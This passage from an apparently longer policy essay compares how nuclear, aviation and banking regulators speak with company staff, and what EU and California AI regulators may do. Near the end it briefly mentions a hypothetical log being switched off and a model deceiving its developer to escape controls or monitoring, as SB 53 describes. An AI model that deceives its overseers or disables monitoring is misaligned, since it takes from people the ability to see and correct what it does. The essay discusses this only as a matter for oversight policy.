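Disclosure is useful mainly because it helps an overseer interpret advice. Before each consultation, experts could list their employers, funders, shares and close personal ties for the past five years, along with any access or computing power they get from a developer. A safety committee could keep a list of perhaps thirty qualified people, including some who have publicly disagreed with one another, and draw two or three at random for each major release. It should pay them from a budget that executives do not control.

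## How regulators speak with working staff

A director who wants a fair sample of opinion has to arrange it herself. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and banking are legally entitled to speak with a company's staff, and some do so every working day. Their record is the best evidence on whether such contact can be routine without preventing managers from running the company.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

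The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US civilian nuclear plants, began stationing its own inspectors at them in the late 1970s. Each operating plant still has at least two, according to NRC (2026). These resident inspectors spend their days at the plant, reading fault reports and watching the staff work.

Inspectors at nuclear plants have much clearer rights than the assessors at OpenAI. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the company must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees," subject to the usual security and radiation checks. It must also give them free use of an office where nobody can watch or overhear a conversation. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

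eCFR's *Consultation with workers during inspections*, part of the online federal code, lets inspectors "consult privately with workers" as far as they think a thorough inspection requires. During an inspection, workers may also privately report anything they believe has led to a violation or a needless exposure to radiation.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) bars a company from firing or otherwise punishing an employee for telling the NRC about a possible violation. An employee who is punished has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate and compensate her. The NRC can also fine the company or revoke its license. No employment contract or legal settlement may discourage an employee from giving the NRC information. A company can still discipline a worker for a legitimate reason, so the two sides may dispute its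 motive. eCFR's *Employee protection*, a matching rule for companies that hold nuclear material, was in force in July 2026.

When the NRC was writing its access rule, one of the objectors argued that it allowed searches without a warrant. The NRC replied that companies had consented to inspections in advance by accepting a license. It also rejected trade secrets as a reason to restrict inspectors, because federal employees must keep such information confidential and the agency checks inspection reports for it before publishing them. AI developers could raise the same two objections, and similar answers would probably work for a regulator's own staff.

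The company runs the plant and is responsible for safety and for correcting violations. A resident inspector with a concern raises it with managers or his own superiors. American reactors have produced around 90% of their maximum possible output for most of the past two decades, with inspectors on site throughout. The inspections may still have burdened the plants, but this record suggests that managers can do their jobs when staff may speak privately with an outsider.

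The safety benefit of these conversations is harder to judge. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. The employee had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of resident inspection happened at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. The water that cools its reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel. In March 2002 the company found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressurized water. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, cites an NRC estimate that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

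The inspectors on site had seen signs of a leak for years. Acid deposits had fouled the building's air coolers so badly that the company cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, kept clogging with acid and rust particles.

The clearest warning came during a refueling shutdown in the spring of 2000. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the senior resident inspector learned of acid on the lid but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals and expected the company to deal with them. The plant's report described red-brown deposits, which suggest corroding steel, and had photographs attached. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that he had shown a report with such photographs to one of the two resident inspectors. That inspector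 did not remember it but said he would not have thought the deposits significant at the time.

More access would not have helped someone who could look at the photographs and miss what they meant. The NRC had the necessary knowledge from tests showing that leaking acid could eat through about four inches of steel a year, but few of its staff knew about the tests.

Information also got lost on its way up the NRC's own reporting line. For about three years, regional staff often discussed the leak at their daily meetings, yet senior regional managers knew little of its history and nobody ordered a closer inspection. The managers considered Davis-Besse a good performer and were busy with plants that worried them more.

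An inspector might have learned more from the people cleaning the lid. During the 2000 shutdown, somebody removed their equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge, and acid remained on the steel. According to the NRC task force, a concern about the cleaning reached the plant's ombudsman, who apparently did not treat it as a concern. The company's quality auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the lid.

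Staff do not always tell a regulator the truth. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2001, when the company was trying to postpone an inspection. A private interview makes it easier for an honest worker to speak, but an inspector still has to examine the equipment in person.

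In a letter, the NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report was not balanced, but its own task force had already concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to put together what it knew. Afterwards the NRC told resident inspectors to screen every problem a plant enters in its repair system. It also trained inspectors on acid corrosion and keeping "a questioning attitude."

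In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that will cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38% but keep two resident inspectors at each plant. It said the industry's strong performance justified the cut and inspectors could concentrate on what matters most. That may be right, but Davis-Besse also had a strong record on paper until the company found the hole.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

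The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorized representatives when the FAA certified its 737 MAX in 2017. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

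Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the software and did not tell the agency.

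In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives learned of the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to.

In 2016 one representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. A second question from a representative was about false sensor readings. Colleagues mostly explained these concerns away. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA did not hear about either concern.

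Designated engineers used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under a system the agency introduced between 2005 and 2009, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts. This was partly meant to spare those experts too many inquiries, which is a reasonable aim, but an international panel that reviewed the certification found that the extra layers prevented people from communicating concerns freely.

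Representatives also felt pressure from the company. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX program told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider such pressure a significant problem. The survey cannot show why particular representatives stayed silent about MCAS. Some may have feared for their careers or believed their colleagues' explanations.

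Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee agreed that withholding information had not always broken a rule. The case is more useful to other regulators for that reason, since people can follow a procedure correctly and still leave out the most important fact. An FAA engineer who had regularly asked the representatives what worried them might have heard about the ten seconds.

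The FAA might still have done nothing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents said that safety concerns would not be addressed, and one complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want." Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the survey may overstate the discontent.

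### The 2020 certification law and later reviews

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Neither the FAA nor a manufacturer may now stop an employee authorized to do work for the FAA from communicating with FAA staff. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners may not interfere with that work, for example by threatening the employee. The FAA must approve each new appointment of such an employee. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command.

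The first reviews were discouraging, but they came too early to judge the law. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure these employees were independent enough, according to HSToday. Later that year the FAA interviewed a small sample of them, and about a third described pressure or other obstacles to acting independently.

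An expert panel required by law reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, that Boeing had reorganized the supervision of its authorized employees, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel also found a disconnect between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

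A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening had blown off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. This was a production failure, so it is little evidence about the new rules for certifying designs, but it showed the FAA that it had also been talking too little with factory workers. Mike Whitaker, then head of the agency, told the Senate that its approach had been too hands-off, with too much auditing of paperwork and too little inspection. He put more inspectors in Boeing's factories, where they could speak with mechanics.

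The law has therefore made contact easier, but nobody has shown that it has made aircraft safer. Because serious design faults are rare, it could take many years to tell. The more practical lesson, from the panel's finding about pay, is that a right to speak to a regulator is less useful if the speaker's manager still writes her annual review.

### Bank examiners and the Segarra dispute

Bank examiners have some of the strongest access of any regulators. American law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The largest banks have permanent teams of examiners who speak with traders, risk managers and lawyers throughout the year. Examiners also meet the directors, usually at least once per examination cycle, so a board can compare what its executives say with what the examiners found. Bank chief executives still have real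 authority under this system.

The New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, hired the lawyer Carmen Segarra in October 2011 and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. She examined how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, such as advising both sides of a deal, and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

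Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published parts of the recordings. Some concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold shares for it temporarily, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. The senior Fed official at Goldman, Michael Silva, privately called the deal "legal but shady." After the team had questioned Goldman about it, one of Segarra's colleagues suggested reassuring the bank that the team's curiosity was not criticism, so that the bank would keep disclosing such deals.

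That suggestion shows how access can weaken a regulator. Examiners who want a company to keep talking freely have a reason to be agreeable, especially when they see the same people every week.

The New York Fed denied Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her because of her performance. Goldman said it did have procedures for handling conflicts. Segarra sued under a law that protects people who report breaches of banking law, but a court dismissed the case in 2014 and an appeals court agreed. The trial judge reasoned that the guidance she accused Goldman of not meeting was only advice, so she had not reported a breach of law. The courts therefore never decided why the New York Fed dismissed her, and a selection from 46 hours of recordings is not enough to establish the reason.

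The evidence of the wider problem is better. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had not done more before the financial crisis. He reported that its examiners deferred too much to banks and that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. Segarra's recordings, made more than two years later, suggest that some of this had not changed.

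The Federal Reserve had a similar problem with Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

A regulator can gain more by better understanding and acting on what staff say than by arranging more conversations. Suppose staff tell an inspector about 80% of serious problems, he understands half of what they tell him, and his agency acts on half of what he understands. The agency deals with 20% of the serious problems. That share would rise to 25% if staff told him everything, but to 32% if he instead understood 80% of what he already hears.

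One remedy for disputes like the one Segarra described would be to let examiners file findings under their own names and require any superior who overrules a finding to write down why. The superior might well be right, since examiners make mistakes, but a later reviewer could judge the reasons without needing a secret recording.

### What AI regulators may do in late 2026

AI developers face much weaker rules on contact with their staff. The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that can investigate them. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, mainly through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026.

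Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code. Developers that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

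These articles do not give the Commission the power to interview employees in private. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but the developer can choose who attends. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents, and to ask staff for explanations when it inspects a large online platform.

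The omission matters because the Commission has to specify what it wants when it demands information. In the example of the switched-off log, the AI Office could demand the researcher's six-page report if it knew the report existed. If it asked only for the company's assessment of the model, it might receive the one-page summary. It would learn which document to request from a ten-minute conversation with the researcher. The AI Office opened a confidential whistleblowing channel in November 2025, but she would have to contact the office first.

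The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to. The panel cannot summon a developer's staff, but it can ask the Commission to request information from the developer on its behalf if it gives good reasons. Outside experts therefore have a formal way to reach the regulator without going through a developer's executives, though they will often have to rely on public evidence to decide when to send an alert.

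California relies on developers' own reports. Under SB 53, developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The act does not give the office power to inspect a laboratory or interview staff.

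The switched-off log might not count as an incident under SB 53. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The researcher's test consisted of ordinary software tasks, so the finding might meet the second condition. The company would be the first to judge whether the 25 suspicious cases show a materially greater risk.

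California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and can use general powers to subpoena witnesses during an investigation. Sworn testimony can be valuable, but a witness will probably say less with a lawyer present than in an informal conversation. The attorney general's separate agreement with OpenAI provides for meetings with the company.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with developers and have no legal power to demand access or interview anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and both companies have since let the two institutes test models and safeguards. The institutes' researchers talk with the companies' researchers during this work, and these conversations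 may be franker than a formal interview. But a company can end them at any time, and its staff have no right to hold them in private.

| Body | What it can require from developers | Private interviews with staff |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office, acting for the Commission | Information, documents and access to models | No express power under the rules for general-purpose models |
| EU scientific panel | Nothing directly; it can alert the AI Office | No |
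| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | No |
| California's attorney general | Evidence and testimony in an investigation | Testimony under subpoena, usually with lawyers present |
| UK and US institutes | Nothing; the work is voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |

None of these bodies has the access to a site and its staff that an NRC inspector has at an ordinary nuclear plant. Lawmakers could copy the nuclear rules fairly directly by giving inspectors the same access as employees, letting them speak privately with staff, and voiding any contract that discourages staff from answering. Placing two resident inspectors at each of six leading developers would take only 12 people. It would be harder to find 12 who could recognize warning signs at an AI laboratory, as a nuclear inspector might recognize red-brown deposits, and to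 persuade them to work for a government salary when the developers would pay them many times more.
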